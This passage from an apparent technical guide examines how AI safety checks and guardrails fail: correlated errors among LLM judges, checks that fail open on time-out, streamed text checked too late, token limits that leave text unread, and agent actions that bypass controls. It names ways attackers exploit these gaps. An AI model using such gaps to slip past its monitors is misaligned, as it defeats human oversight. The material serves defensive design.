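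The formula for two checks requires the rate at which both are wrong. These percentages can't be used in it directly because they describe which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong, and a check with only two possible verdicts has only one way to be wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes closer. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the two models' accuracy. For pass-or-flag verdicts from two checks with the same error rate, it equals the correlation ρ. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They warn that people may come to rely more on AI oversight just as its blind spots become more widely shared.

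More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time in one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

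Using many models doesn't eliminate shared failures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. They were wrong on about a third of the items on average, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. If these had been safety checks that could each block a text, about 5% of texts would still have received a wrong verdict from all nine.

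Perhaps these were the hardest items, as in the example of the extension lead. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by smaller models' performance, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between the leading models in their main test. Similar training is a plausible explanation for the rest, though neither study proves it. If it is the main cause, a person or an ordinary pattern-matching rule might catch some of the violations that every language model misses.

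A comparison closer to the choice between one model and several comes from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, who measured correlations on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The correlation was highest when the same model answered a question again. The table applies these and the other measured correlations to two checks that each miss 10% of violations:

| Pair of verdicts | Correlation | Both would miss |
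|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again (Liu) | 0.68 | 7.1% |
| Leading models from different companies, safety data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Different models in one family (Liu) | 0.52 | 5.7% |
| Models from different families (Liu) | 0.47 | 5.2% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |

The last column is only a rough guide. The tasks differed, the models often made more errors than the assumed 10%, and a correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at another. Still, every estimate is several times the 1% expected if the errors were independent.

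### Choosing a model for the second check

Choosing the second model from another family may reduce shared failures only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

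This is possible because the combined error rate depends on each model's own errors as well as on the correlation. In the shop's example, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the combined miss rate from 5.5% to 4.6%. Keeping the correlation at 0.5 and reducing each check's miss rate from 10% to 8% lowers it to 4.3%. A developer who replaces a good second check with a worse but less similar one could therefore end up with less protection.

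Hossain and colleagues found a more extreme version of this trade-off. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. At that correlation, a check with an 8% error rate and one with a 34% error rate would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases. Two leading models with 8% error rates and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong in 4.8%. Using a small model instead of a second leading model would improve protection slightly, but it might also block a third of the shop's harmless questions.

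Pairing models that differ in how readily they reach a verdict may help more than pairing models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), choosing a second model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the judge. The largest gain, 10.0 points, came from combining a model that was reluctant to decide with a more decisive one. The arrangement whose errors most resembled the judge's gained only 3.0 points. The paper tested only six arrangements and two judges, so this pattern needs more testing before it can serve as a rule for choosing models.

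### Checks of different kinds

Checks may overlap less if they look for different things or read different parts of the system. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, tested this at Oracle with a set of guardrails for software agents, including groups of agents that send each other messages. If the guardrails disagree, the strictest verdict wins, so any of them can block an action. They fall into three kinds:

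- **Local checks** use a language model to look for hostile instructions in what an agent reads, and for sensitive actions that the user didn't ask for.
- **Role checks** use a model to assess whether the content of a message fits the job of the agent that sends or receives it.
- **Code checks** apply fixed rules about which agents may communicate, in what format and with what capabilities.

The researchers switched these on in different combinations and ran attacks from six benchmarks against agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra:

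| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code | 26.4% |
| Role | 21.7% |
| Role and code | 22.0% |
| Local | 7.8% |
| Local and code | 7.7% |
| Local and role | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

Of the three kinds of check, local checks by themselves prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the effect of the code checks was within the margin of error. The benchmarks may contain few attacks that break fixed rules about routes and formats, so a system that faces such attacks might gain more from code checks.

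Without any checks, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. Local checks alone let through 29% of those, and role checks alone let through 80%. If the two kinds of check had independent errors, 6.2% of all attacks would have succeeded against both together. The actual figure was 5.1%, so the role checks added slightly more protection than would be expected from their performance alone.

This happened because the checks covered different dangers. In a benchmark of attacks meant to make models waste computing power, local checks stopped every attack and role checks had no effect. In a benchmark of attacks that spread between agents, role checks cut the success rate from 24.0% to 12.0%, while local checks barely changed it.

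In a benchmark about leaks of private information, both kinds of check were useful, and they overlapped more. Local checks alone lowered the success rate from 23.1% to 10.2%, and role checks alone lowered it to 5.7%. Together they lowered it to 4.4%, compared with the 2.5% expected if their errors were independent. The margins of error are wide, but the result fits the usual pattern, in which checks for the same danger share some of their failures.

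In one example, an agent preparing a quiz for one student received a request that widened its access to all students' records. The local and code checks let the request through, but a role check blocked it because the agent's job didn't require those records. The full set of guardrails reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed only slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%.

Even these guardrails have a common cause of failure. Developers can set a time limit for checking each event, and if time runs out, the software cancels the unfinished checks and lets the event through. A slow server could therefore disable checks that otherwise fail for different reasons.

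Using different methods can also help when two checks look for the same danger. For example, Anthropic found that probes and external classifiers had less correlated errors.

### What separate calls to one model still preserve

Several calls to one model provide much less backup than the same number of independent checks would, but they still provide some. With Liu's correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers, 71 of 1,000 violations would get past two checks that each miss 10%. If a merged call kept the same accuracy but its two verdicts always failed together, 100 would get through. Merging would then let through 29 more violations per 1,000. A developer who assumed the separate checks were independent would predict 90 more.

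Those repeated answers all came from asking one model the same question. Two safety checks usually have different instructions, which may make their errors less alike, but the evidence is mixed, so a developer can't assume that they will. Hossain and colleagues gave small models two different prompts for the same comparison task. The correlation between errors from two prompts to one model was 0.08 lower than the correlation between errors from different models in one dataset, and 0.19 higher in another.

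Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduce the halo effect, which also suggests that merging makes a judge's errors on different rules more alike. However, the experiment didn't include two rules that could catch the same danger.

Letting checks read different evidence at different times may bring the largest benefit. The shop's jailbreak check reads the question, and its harmful-advice check reads the draft. A question may look harmless even when the answer contains an obviously dangerous tip. Although MAS-Guard's model-based checks run on Google's Gemma 4, its local and role checks assess different things, and using both stopped more attacks than using either alone.

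Checks that run in separate calls are also easier to make more independent later. If the shop finds that its two checks miss the same attempts, it can move one to another model or replace it with a trained classifier without changing the other.

Those shared misses are hard to find because the developer may never notice a violation that gets past every check. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without human labels by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A developer could try this with its judges by asking in separate calls whether a draft is safe and whether it is unsafe, but this can't detect a dangerous draft that both judges consistently call safe. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions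 revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

The shop can measure this more directly with a set of labelled violations. Suppose it collects 200 attempts that each check should stop, and each check misses 20 of them. Both checks would miss about 2 of the same attempts if their failures were independent, and about 14 if their failures had a correlation of 0.68. The shop can then run the merged call on the same 200 attempts and count its misses among those that at least one separate check caught.

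## Checks that are skipped, sampled or run too late to block

Running a check on 200 labelled attempts shows how well it works when it reads each one in full and has time to finish. In live use it may do neither. The protection a check gives is

$$\text{share of violations blocked} = \text{share the check reads in time} \times (1 - \text{miss rate})$$

and a test of this kind measures only the miss rate. A developer can therefore keep a check with excellent test results and still lose most of its protection.

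### Checking a sample

Suppose the heater shop saves money by running its harmful-advice check on a random 20% of answers, and the check misses 5% of the dangerous tips in those answers. It catches 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%, of all dangerous tips. Improving the check would hardly help, since even a perfect one would catch only 20%. A check that ran on every answer but missed half the dangerous tips would catch 50%.

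Sampling is also a poor alternative to merging. At the prices used earlier, a merged call that returns only verdicts costs about 43% as much as three separate calls. For the same money, the shop could run the separate calls on 43% of its answers and catch about 40% of violations. The merged call would have to miss 60% of violations to do as badly, and no measured loss on simple rules is close to that large.

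The shop would do better to choose which answers to check. If answers about electrical products made up 20% of the total but contained 80% of the dangerous tips, checking only those answers would catch 76% of all dangerous tips.

A random sample is more useful for measurement. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous tip, 26,000 answers contain 26 of them, and checking a fifth of the answers will find about five. The shop then knows it has a problem, but five cases are too few for a good estimate of the problem's size.

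### Streaming, step by step

Many chat applications stream their answers. Fox (2025), in *The importance of streaming for LLM-powered chat applications*, notes that all of Microsoft's open-source templates for such applications support it. A streamed answer goes through four steps:

1. The answering model writes a token and passes it to the application's server.
2. The server sends the token to the user at once or holds it in a buffer, a temporary store.
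3. The check reads the text collected so far and returns a verdict.
4. The server releases the buffer, stops the stream, or tells the user's screen to remove text it has already shown.

How much the user can read before the verdict depends on what the server does in step 2. In the shop's example, the jailbreak check takes 0.3 seconds, and the answering model needs 0.5 seconds to start and 2.5 seconds to write 250 tokens. The slower of the two draft checks takes 0.6 seconds. If it takes equally long on a short piece of text, and the server can check one piece while the next is arriving, the options compare as follows:

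| Arrangement | First word | Last word | What the customer may have read when the check flags a tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 3.9 s | 3.9 s | Nothing |
| Check 50 tokens at a time before release | 1.9 s | 3.9 s | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Check alongside delivery | 0.8 s | 3.3 s | The tip, and whatever followed it before the verdict |

**Holding back the whole answer** is the default in OpenAI's guardrail software. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this where compliance is critical. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests between applications and models, does the same when it uses Google's screening service, Model Armor. This adds delay but keeps Model Armor from judging half-written instructions to a tool.

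**Checking in chunks** is the default for streamed answers on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes how the service fills a buffer, checks it, then releases it or returns an error. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls the same arrangement "synchronous" mode.

Smaller chunks shorten the wait but require more checks. With 200-token chunks, the shop's customer would wait 3.4 seconds for the first word, only half a second less than for the whole answer. With 50-token chunks, the wait falls to 1.9 seconds, but the shop needs five checks per answer instead of one. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same trade-off for another gateway, where a smaller buffer means faster rejection but more guardrail calls.

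Checking an answer in chunks can also miss a violation. An answer might explain at the start that the tilt switch cuts the power, and suggest much later that a strip of tape will hold "it" down. A check that reads only the later chunk may miss the violation because that chunk doesn't show what "it" refers to. NVIDIA's guardrail software reduces this problem by carrying text over from one chunk to the next, 50 tokens by default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Rereading the whole answer each time would solve the problem but use more tokens.

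**Checking the answer while sending it** removes the wait. Microsoft calls this the Asynchronous Filter and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, that is as long as the shop's entire answer. In one example from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's stop signal applies to about 990 characters that the service has already sent.

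Removing text that users have already seen is usually the developer's job. Microsoft stops the stream and strongly recommends that applications act on its signals, such as by removing the text from the screen. It suggests this mode for internal tools and creative writing, and the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. AWS blocks the chunks that come after a violation, but warns that its asynchronous mode can't mask personal data. Portkey, another gateway, only reports its verdict on a streamed answer, so the developer has to write the code that hides the answer or requests a new one.

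The faster mode is sometimes the default. When a developer turns on streaming, NVIDIA's software sends each chunk to the user before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* warns that the user will already have received the text when a check blocks it. Developers may also choose the faster mode without thinking of it as a safety decision. Vercel's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter among the solutions users have reported for slow, jerky streaming.

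### Time-outs that let requests through

When a check breaks down or takes too long, the software can either let the request through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Several large providers fail open by default.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can send each action to an outside security service for approval before the agent takes it. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, if no verdict arrives within one second, the agent goes ahead unless an administrator has chosen to block the action instead. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the guide to one such security service, confirms both the time limit and the option to block.

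One second is a tight limit for some of the checks described earlier. StepGuard averaged 0.6 seconds per check, and two rival guards took about 0.9 seconds, so some of their calls would probably exceed it. AgentGuard took 2 to 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, and at that speed it would never block anything under this default.

If 5% of calls run over the time limit at random, a check with a 5% miss rate blocks about 90% of violations instead of 95%. But time-outs are unlikely to be random, because they cluster when a server is busy and long conversations take longer to read. An attacker might therefore cause a time-out by sending a very long message.

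Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, also fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered. The response still carries the usual success code, so the developer has to check the filter results for an error message. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that the platform skips screening when Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a testing-tool company, points out that an answer without a block signal therefore doesn't prove that it was screened. It advises developers to log skipped checks separately from clean verdicts.

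A small mistake can switch off a check permanently. In OpenAI's guardrail software, a check that can't run, for example because its settings name an invalid model, counts by default as having found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, although the application keeps running without the check. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

Failing open keeps a service available. If 1% of the shop's checks failed and the software blocked every unchecked message, it would turn away 260 of 26,000 harmless questions, as many as a false-alarm rate of 1% would. The shop could reduce that number by retrying failed checks or falling back on a fast pattern rule.

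A time-out does more harm when checks are merged, because the software loses every verdict at once. It is also more likely if the merged call has to explain every verdict.

Some checks finish on time but block nothing because of their settings. Google's standard command for enabling Model Armor across a project starts it in a mode that only records violations. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in this mode so that developers can see how many messages the filters would block. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "detect mode". This is a sensible way to test a check, as long as developers turn on blocking afterwards.

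### Checks that read only part of the text

Model Armor checks each prompt and each response separately, without the conversation history. A check on the response "Yes, that should work fine" would therefore not include the customer's question about taping down the tilt switch. According to Google Cloud, the service also doesn't decode text in encodings such as Base64 or scan links after the first 256. Its integration with the Gemini platform doesn't screen uploaded documents.

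A 2025 version of Google Cloud's overview warned that when text exceeds a filter's token limit, detection becomes less accurate and the service returns no error. Uber rejects prompts that exceed its limit so that it never checks only part of a prompt.

A length limit weakens a check more against attackers than against accidents. If a check reads only the first 4,000 tokens of a 5,000-token message, an address pasted in by mistake has about a one-in-five chance of falling in the unread part. An attacker who knows the limit can put a hostile instruction there every time.

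Settings also determine which texts a check receives. By default, Kong's connection to Amazon's guardrails checks only the model's input. The open-source gateway agentgateway sends Model Armor only the message text of a response and skips the check if there is none. A response that contains only a tool call may therefore go unchecked.

### Actions that bypass the checks

Microsoft's security software checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, because an attacker who influences the agent's plans can do damage using only actions the agent has permission to take (Microsoft, 2026). But many products check only some kinds of action.

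OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers attach guardrails to tools, but only to functions the developers define. These guardrails don't cover transfers from one agent to another, or OpenAI's built-in tools for operating a computer, running system commands and editing files, which are among the most powerful an agent can have.

In Microsoft's Foundry platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail screens user messages and final answers for violence but has no controls for tools, so the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses go unscreened. The shop could make the same mistake by giving its refund agent the guardrail it wrote for its chatbot.

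In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues released guardscope, a program that measures how many of an agent's actions a control actually checks. They started from the harness, the program that runs the agent's model and carries out the actions it chooses, and listed 15 paths from there to an effect in the outside world. They then worked out which paths a control could check from different positions:

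| Position of the control | Paths it always checks (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tools | 3 |
| Inside the harness | 5 |
| Inside the harness, plus a gateway | 5 |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. A control there covers the most paths but has the least information about what an action means. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool asked for it or why. Adding a gateway to a control inside the harness provides more information about some actions but doesn't cover any new paths.

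Toyoda and colleagues sorted dozens of existing products and configurations by position, relying mostly on documentation and source code. Gateways were the largest group, and only one product, ActPlane, enforced its rules in the kernel.

guardscope itself works in two stages. It first predicts from a control's source code which paths the control can check. It then has a real harness carry out 15 fixed actions, replaying them from a script so that every run is the same and no language model is involved. A sensor in the kernel records what happened, and guardscope compares this record with the control's own log. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through the control, "bypassed" if it took effect without doing so, and "prevented" if something else stopped it, such as a network block. Before each run, the control must refuse a forbidden action, so that guardscope doesn't mistake a control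 that is still starting up for one with gaps.

The researchers tested two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, with controls that included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, agentgateway and ActPlane. Checks inside the harness and at a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly.

ActPlane also checked seven of the 15 actions, but a different seven. It missed every tool call and one network message because it monitors only some of the events that pass through the kernel. Together, the two arrangements should check 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls, but they didn't test this combination.

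These figures describe a fixed list of actions, so the share of a real agent's actions that goes unchecked may not be half. The listed actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that a rule had the chance to stop the action, and the rule may be wrong.

Blocking a route can be cheaper than checking what the agent does through it. In the tests, a network block stopped both of the agent's direct connections without using a judge. If the heater shop blocks every route to its payment system except one refund tool, it needs to check only that tool.

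### When a late check is good enough

A late check is reasonable if someone can still prevent or undo the harm when the verdict arrives. A customer who reads the tip about the tape has to find some tape before anything dangerous happens, so removing the tip two seconds later and showing a warning may prevent an accident. A check that late doesn't help if the response reveals another customer's address, which the reader can't unlearn, or gives dangerous instructions that a jailbreaker has already copied.

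Late checks can also support action against accounts. Besides its filters, Microsoft monitors the use of Azure OpenAI for content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its terms. Even the shop's 19% catch rate would be useful here. If each attempt has an independent 19% chance of being caught, someone who makes ten attempts has an 88% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.81¹⁰). But on average, about four attempts get through before the first flag. This works against persistent, low-level abuse, but not against someone who needs only one success or can easily open another account.

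A check on an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, has to finish before the action starts, and a time-out should block the action. OpenAI recommends making an agent wait for its checks when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and pausing for a person's approval before sensitive actions such as cancelling an order.

A developer can sometimes make an action reversible instead. If the shop's agent approves refunds immediately but the payment system sends the money an hour later, the customer gets an instant reply and a slow check can still stop a fraudulent payment.

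## Running separate checks in parallel and sharing their computation

Developers can make separate checks faster or less expensive without merging or delaying them. The checks can run at the same time, reuse stored computation, run on smaller models, or use numbers the answering model already calculated. All of these designs keep one verdict per check, but they differ in what the checks share.

### Running checks at the same time

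When checks run as parallel calls, each can have its own prompt, model and provider. They share only the program that sends out the text and collects the verdicts. The customer waits only for the slowest check, but the heater shop still pays for every call.

The program would save almost nothing by stopping early. Traefik sells a gateway that sends each message to several checks at once. According to Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the gateway cancels the remaining checks as soon as one blocks the message or returns an error. But about 98% of the shop's messages are harmless, and every check has to run to the end on those.

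Early cancellation also loses information. If a draft contains both another customer's address and the tip about the tape, the shop will record only the violation whose check finished first. A developer who wants to know how often two checks catch the same attempts has to let both finish, at least on a sample of messages.

Checks that change the text shouldn't run in parallel with others. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that such checks can give different results depending on timing. If one check replaces phone numbers with asterisks while another reads the message, the second may receive the original or the masked version, so the masking has to come first. NVIDIA also expects little gain for checks that do heavy computing on the application's own processor, because they compete for it. Running in parallel helps most when the checks wait for outside services.

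Some settings can make the checks run one after another instead of in parallel. Traefik's gateway runs checks in parallel only if the developer lists them inside one component; checks in separate components run in sequence. NVIDIA's faster engine supports only certain checks. If the settings include an unsupported check, the software issues a warning and falls back to an older engine, which needs its own setting for parallel checks. A team can detect both problems by comparing the total delay with that of the slowest check.

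### Starting the answer before the checks finish

The jailbreak check can also run alongside the answering model, as OpenAI's latency guide suggests. NVIDIA calls this speculative generation, and its software handles three cases:

- If the check finishes first and flags the question, the software cancels the answer and sends a refusal.
- If the check finishes first and passes the question, the software waits for the answer.
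- If the answer finishes first, the software holds it until the verdict arrives, and discards it if the check flags the question.

In the shop, this takes the jailbreak check's 0.3 seconds off the customer's wait, cutting it from 3.9 seconds to 3.6, but it spends computing on answers that nobody reads. In an NVIDIA example, 2% of requests are unsafe, close to the shop's share. The shop's check flags about 457 of the 508 jailbreak attempts, plus 260 harmless questions, so the software would discard at most 717 of 26,508 answers, or 2.7%. Most of those would take less computing than a full answer, because the check usually finishes before the answering model has written its first word.

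The design preserves protection because the software waits for the verdict on the question, in addition to checking the answer afterwards. NVIDIA's argument that the answer checks keep any unsafe answer from reaching the user is too optimistic, since those checks also miss some. The feature is still experimental and doesn't work with streaming.

An agent can do damage before it finishes its answer. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on the user's message alongside the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may have used tokens or run tools before a check flags the message.

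Suppose the shop's refund agent needs half a second to start and another half second to write a refund order, and the jailbreak check finishes within one second for 95% of requests. For the other 5%, the refund goes out before the check finishes. If the slow requests are spread at random, a check that would catch 90% of attempts stops only 85.5%. As with time-outs, an attacker could lower that further with a long message.

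Making the agent wait for the check solves the problem but delays every request. The shop could instead make only the refund tool wait. The agent would look up the order and read the manual while the jailbreak check ran, and the software would hold the refund until the check passed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. This matters especially in a chain of agents, because the toolkit's message checks cover only the first agent and its answer checks cover only the last.

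### Three checks on one model

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three checks that run in parallel just before each tool call. The checks determine whether the call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is irrelevant or redundant. The researchers, most of them at the agent company Vectara, wrote 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance.

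All three prompts go to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If any check flags a problem, the software combines the feedback and the agent tries again. After two failed retries, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

Without the checks, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 429 scenarios and failed in 151. The checks turned 30 of those failures into successes and 2 of the successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 74% to 79%.

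Naik and colleagues also tried the cheaper option of adding safety instructions to the agent's own prompt. Across six models, the instructions changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points, while the separate checks added 2.8 to 7.7 points and did better with every model. The instructions added only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 they achieved most of the separate checks' gain at almost no cost.

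This comparison somewhat favours the checks, because they also gave the agent feedback and another try. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the results, so an agent may have scored well because it had revised its plan to satisfy the checks. Its scores agreed with human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

The separate prompts keep each verdict from affecting the others, but all three checks use the same model and therefore share its blind spots and would all stop in an outage. Naik and colleagues didn't test a merged version, so their results don't show how much the separation contributed. The checks also look mainly for mistakes in using tools, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

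### Storing the conversation once

Making three parallel calls still means paying to process the same conversation three times. Prompt caching reduces this cost. When a model reads text, it calculates numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it needs to process later tokens. OpenAI stores these numbers and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text.

A token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so changing one word makes everything stored from that point on unusable. Each check's prompt therefore has to put the shared conversation first and its own policy last. Many developers instead write each policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cache covers tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. With that order, three checks with different system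 prompts can't share any of the conversation's cached computation.

To share computation, the checks must also use the same model, and often the same tool and reasoning settings. They reuse the model's cached computation for the conversation, but each check has its own policy and verdict.

Suppose storing text costs *w* times the normal price per token and reading stored text costs *r* times the normal price. For a conversation of C tokens and n policies of P tokens each, the cost in normal-price tokens is

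$$\text{separate with caching} = C\,\big(w + (n-1)\,r\big) + nP$$

In the earlier example of a 2,000-token conversation and three 300-token policies, three separate calls cost the equivalent of 3,300 tokens if reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price and storing it costs nothing extra. That is close to the merged call's 2,900. But as of December 2026, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price for storing text, and so does OpenAI on its newer models. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price on most of these models and as little as a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

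| Arrangement | Cost in normal-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Three separate calls, no caching | 6,900 |
| Three calls at the same moment, caching on, nothing stored yet | 8,400 |
| One call first, then two that reuse its text at a tenth of the price | 3,800 |
| The same, at a fortieth of the price | 3,500 |
| One merged call, no caching | 2,900 |

Calls that start at the same moment cost the most because stored text becomes available only when the first response begins. None of the three calls can reuse stored text, so the shop pays to store the conversation three times. To get the discount, the shop has to send one check first and wait for its reply to start, which loses some of the time saved by running the checks in parallel. If the harmful-advice check's reply begins after 0.4 seconds, a personal-data check that takes 0.4 seconds may not finish until 0.8 seconds have passed. In parallel,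 both would finish within 0.6 seconds.

OpenAI offers a way around this called prewarming. A developer sends the shared text ahead of time, and the model stores it without generating any output. The shop could do this while the answering model drafts its reply. When the draft is ready, all the checks can start together, and each reads only the draft and its own policy at full price. With a 200-token draft, the three checks would cost about as much as 4,290 normal-price tokens, assuming prewarming costs the same as ordinary storage.

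Developers can easily lose the discount without noticing. Anthropic's automatic caching stores everything up to the end of the prompt, including the policy. The next check ends with a different policy, so it doesn't match the stored prompt, and the developer pays to store the conversation again. To avoid this, the developer has to mark the end of the conversation explicitly. OpenAI's newer models don't cache anything shorter than 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic's minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 depending on the model, so a one-line question with a short answer is too short to cache.

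Even with a correct setup, calls sometimes miss the cache because OpenAI spreads heavy traffic over several machines, each with its own stored text. In the shop's example, caching lowers the bill if at least about a third of the later calls can reuse the stored conversation.

If the policies are long and the text is short, the policy should come first. In the earlier example of a 200-token draft and three 1,000-token policies, checks on every customer's draft can reuse the stored policies. Each check then costs as much as 300 normal-price tokens, and all three cost as much as 900, compared with 3,600 without caching. Uber's guardrail stores its fixed instructions this way. The method works only with steady traffic, because by default Anthropic keeps stored text for five minutes after its last use.

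The remaining difference in cost is small. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs 10 cents per million input tokens. Reading the input would cost $380 per million answers with three cached calls and $290 with one merged call. Over the shop's 26,508 messages, the difference comes to about $2.40.

### Small models and short verdicts

The shop can also lower the price of each call by using small models trained for one kind of check. In an example from NVIDIA, a 70-billion-parameter model writes the answers, while two 8-billion-parameter models check for unsafe content and off-topic questions. If such models return single-token verdicts, as Uber's does, several can run in parallel without adding much delay. Because each is trained separately, they also share fewer causes of failure than three prompts to one model.

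*How Reddit Built a LLM Guardrails Platform* (Akiri and Raithel, 2025) describes a central service that screens text for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harassment, sexual material and violence before it reaches the company's language models. Reddit had found that the guardrails supplied with general models worked poorly on its traffic, partly because technical questions often set off false alarms. The service returns a separate risk score for each category, and each Reddit product can set its own policy for acting on the scores. Akiri and Raithel report that 99% of requests finish in under 25 milliseconds and that the service has an F1 score of 0.97.

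F1 combines misses and false alarms in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{violations caught}}{2 \times \text{violations caught} + \text{violations missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A perfect check has an F1 of 1, but the score depends heavily on how common violations are in the test. A check that misses 3% of violations and flags 3% of harmless items scores 0.97 if half the test items are violations. On the heater shop's traffic, the same check would catch 493 attempts, miss 15 and raise 780 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55. Reddit's score is therefore hard to compare with anyone else's, and a developer can't tell from it how many harmless messages the service blocks.

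The choice of test matters for other guard models too. *PGuard* (2026), a study by a team at Alibaba, compared five guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On users' questions, their average F1 scores were all between 0.81 and 0.83. On answers, however, one of the five, WildGuard, scored 0.99 in one test and 0.43 in another. A developer who chooses a small model by its published average could get one that performs badly on the shop's kind of question.

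Small guard models are also cheap only compared with the answering model. In the Alibaba team's measurements, adding a second large guard model raised the total cost of serving answers to as much as 2.7 times the original.

If the shop runs its own servers, several checks can share one small model through adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of a base model. The common LoRA design changes a weight matrix W into W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, then B and A together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The shop could keep one adapter for personal data and another for harmful advice in memory using little more space than one model needs. It could then retrain either check without affecting the other.

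Adapters usually save memory but not the time spent processing the conversation. They change the model's weights and therefore the keys and values it calculates, so the model normally has to process the conversation again for each check.

### How a probe works

Probes avoid the second reading altogether. For each token, every layer of the answering model produces a list of activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all the layers into one long list ψₜ for token t, and estimate the probability that the conversation is harmful as

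$$p_t = \sigma\big(w^\top \psi_t + b\big)$$

The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, where *w* contains one trained weight for each number, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any score into a value between 0 and 1.

If the model has L layers that each produce d numbers, the probe's sum takes about 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations for Google's Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. The assumed dimensions may be too small. With 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per layer, which is probably closer, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, and the classifier would still need about 12,000 times as many.

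Merging the probes would save too little computation to matter. Ten separate probes for ten rules would need about 3.8 million operations per token, or 0.05% of what the small classifier needs. Each probe would keep its own weights, threshold and verdict.

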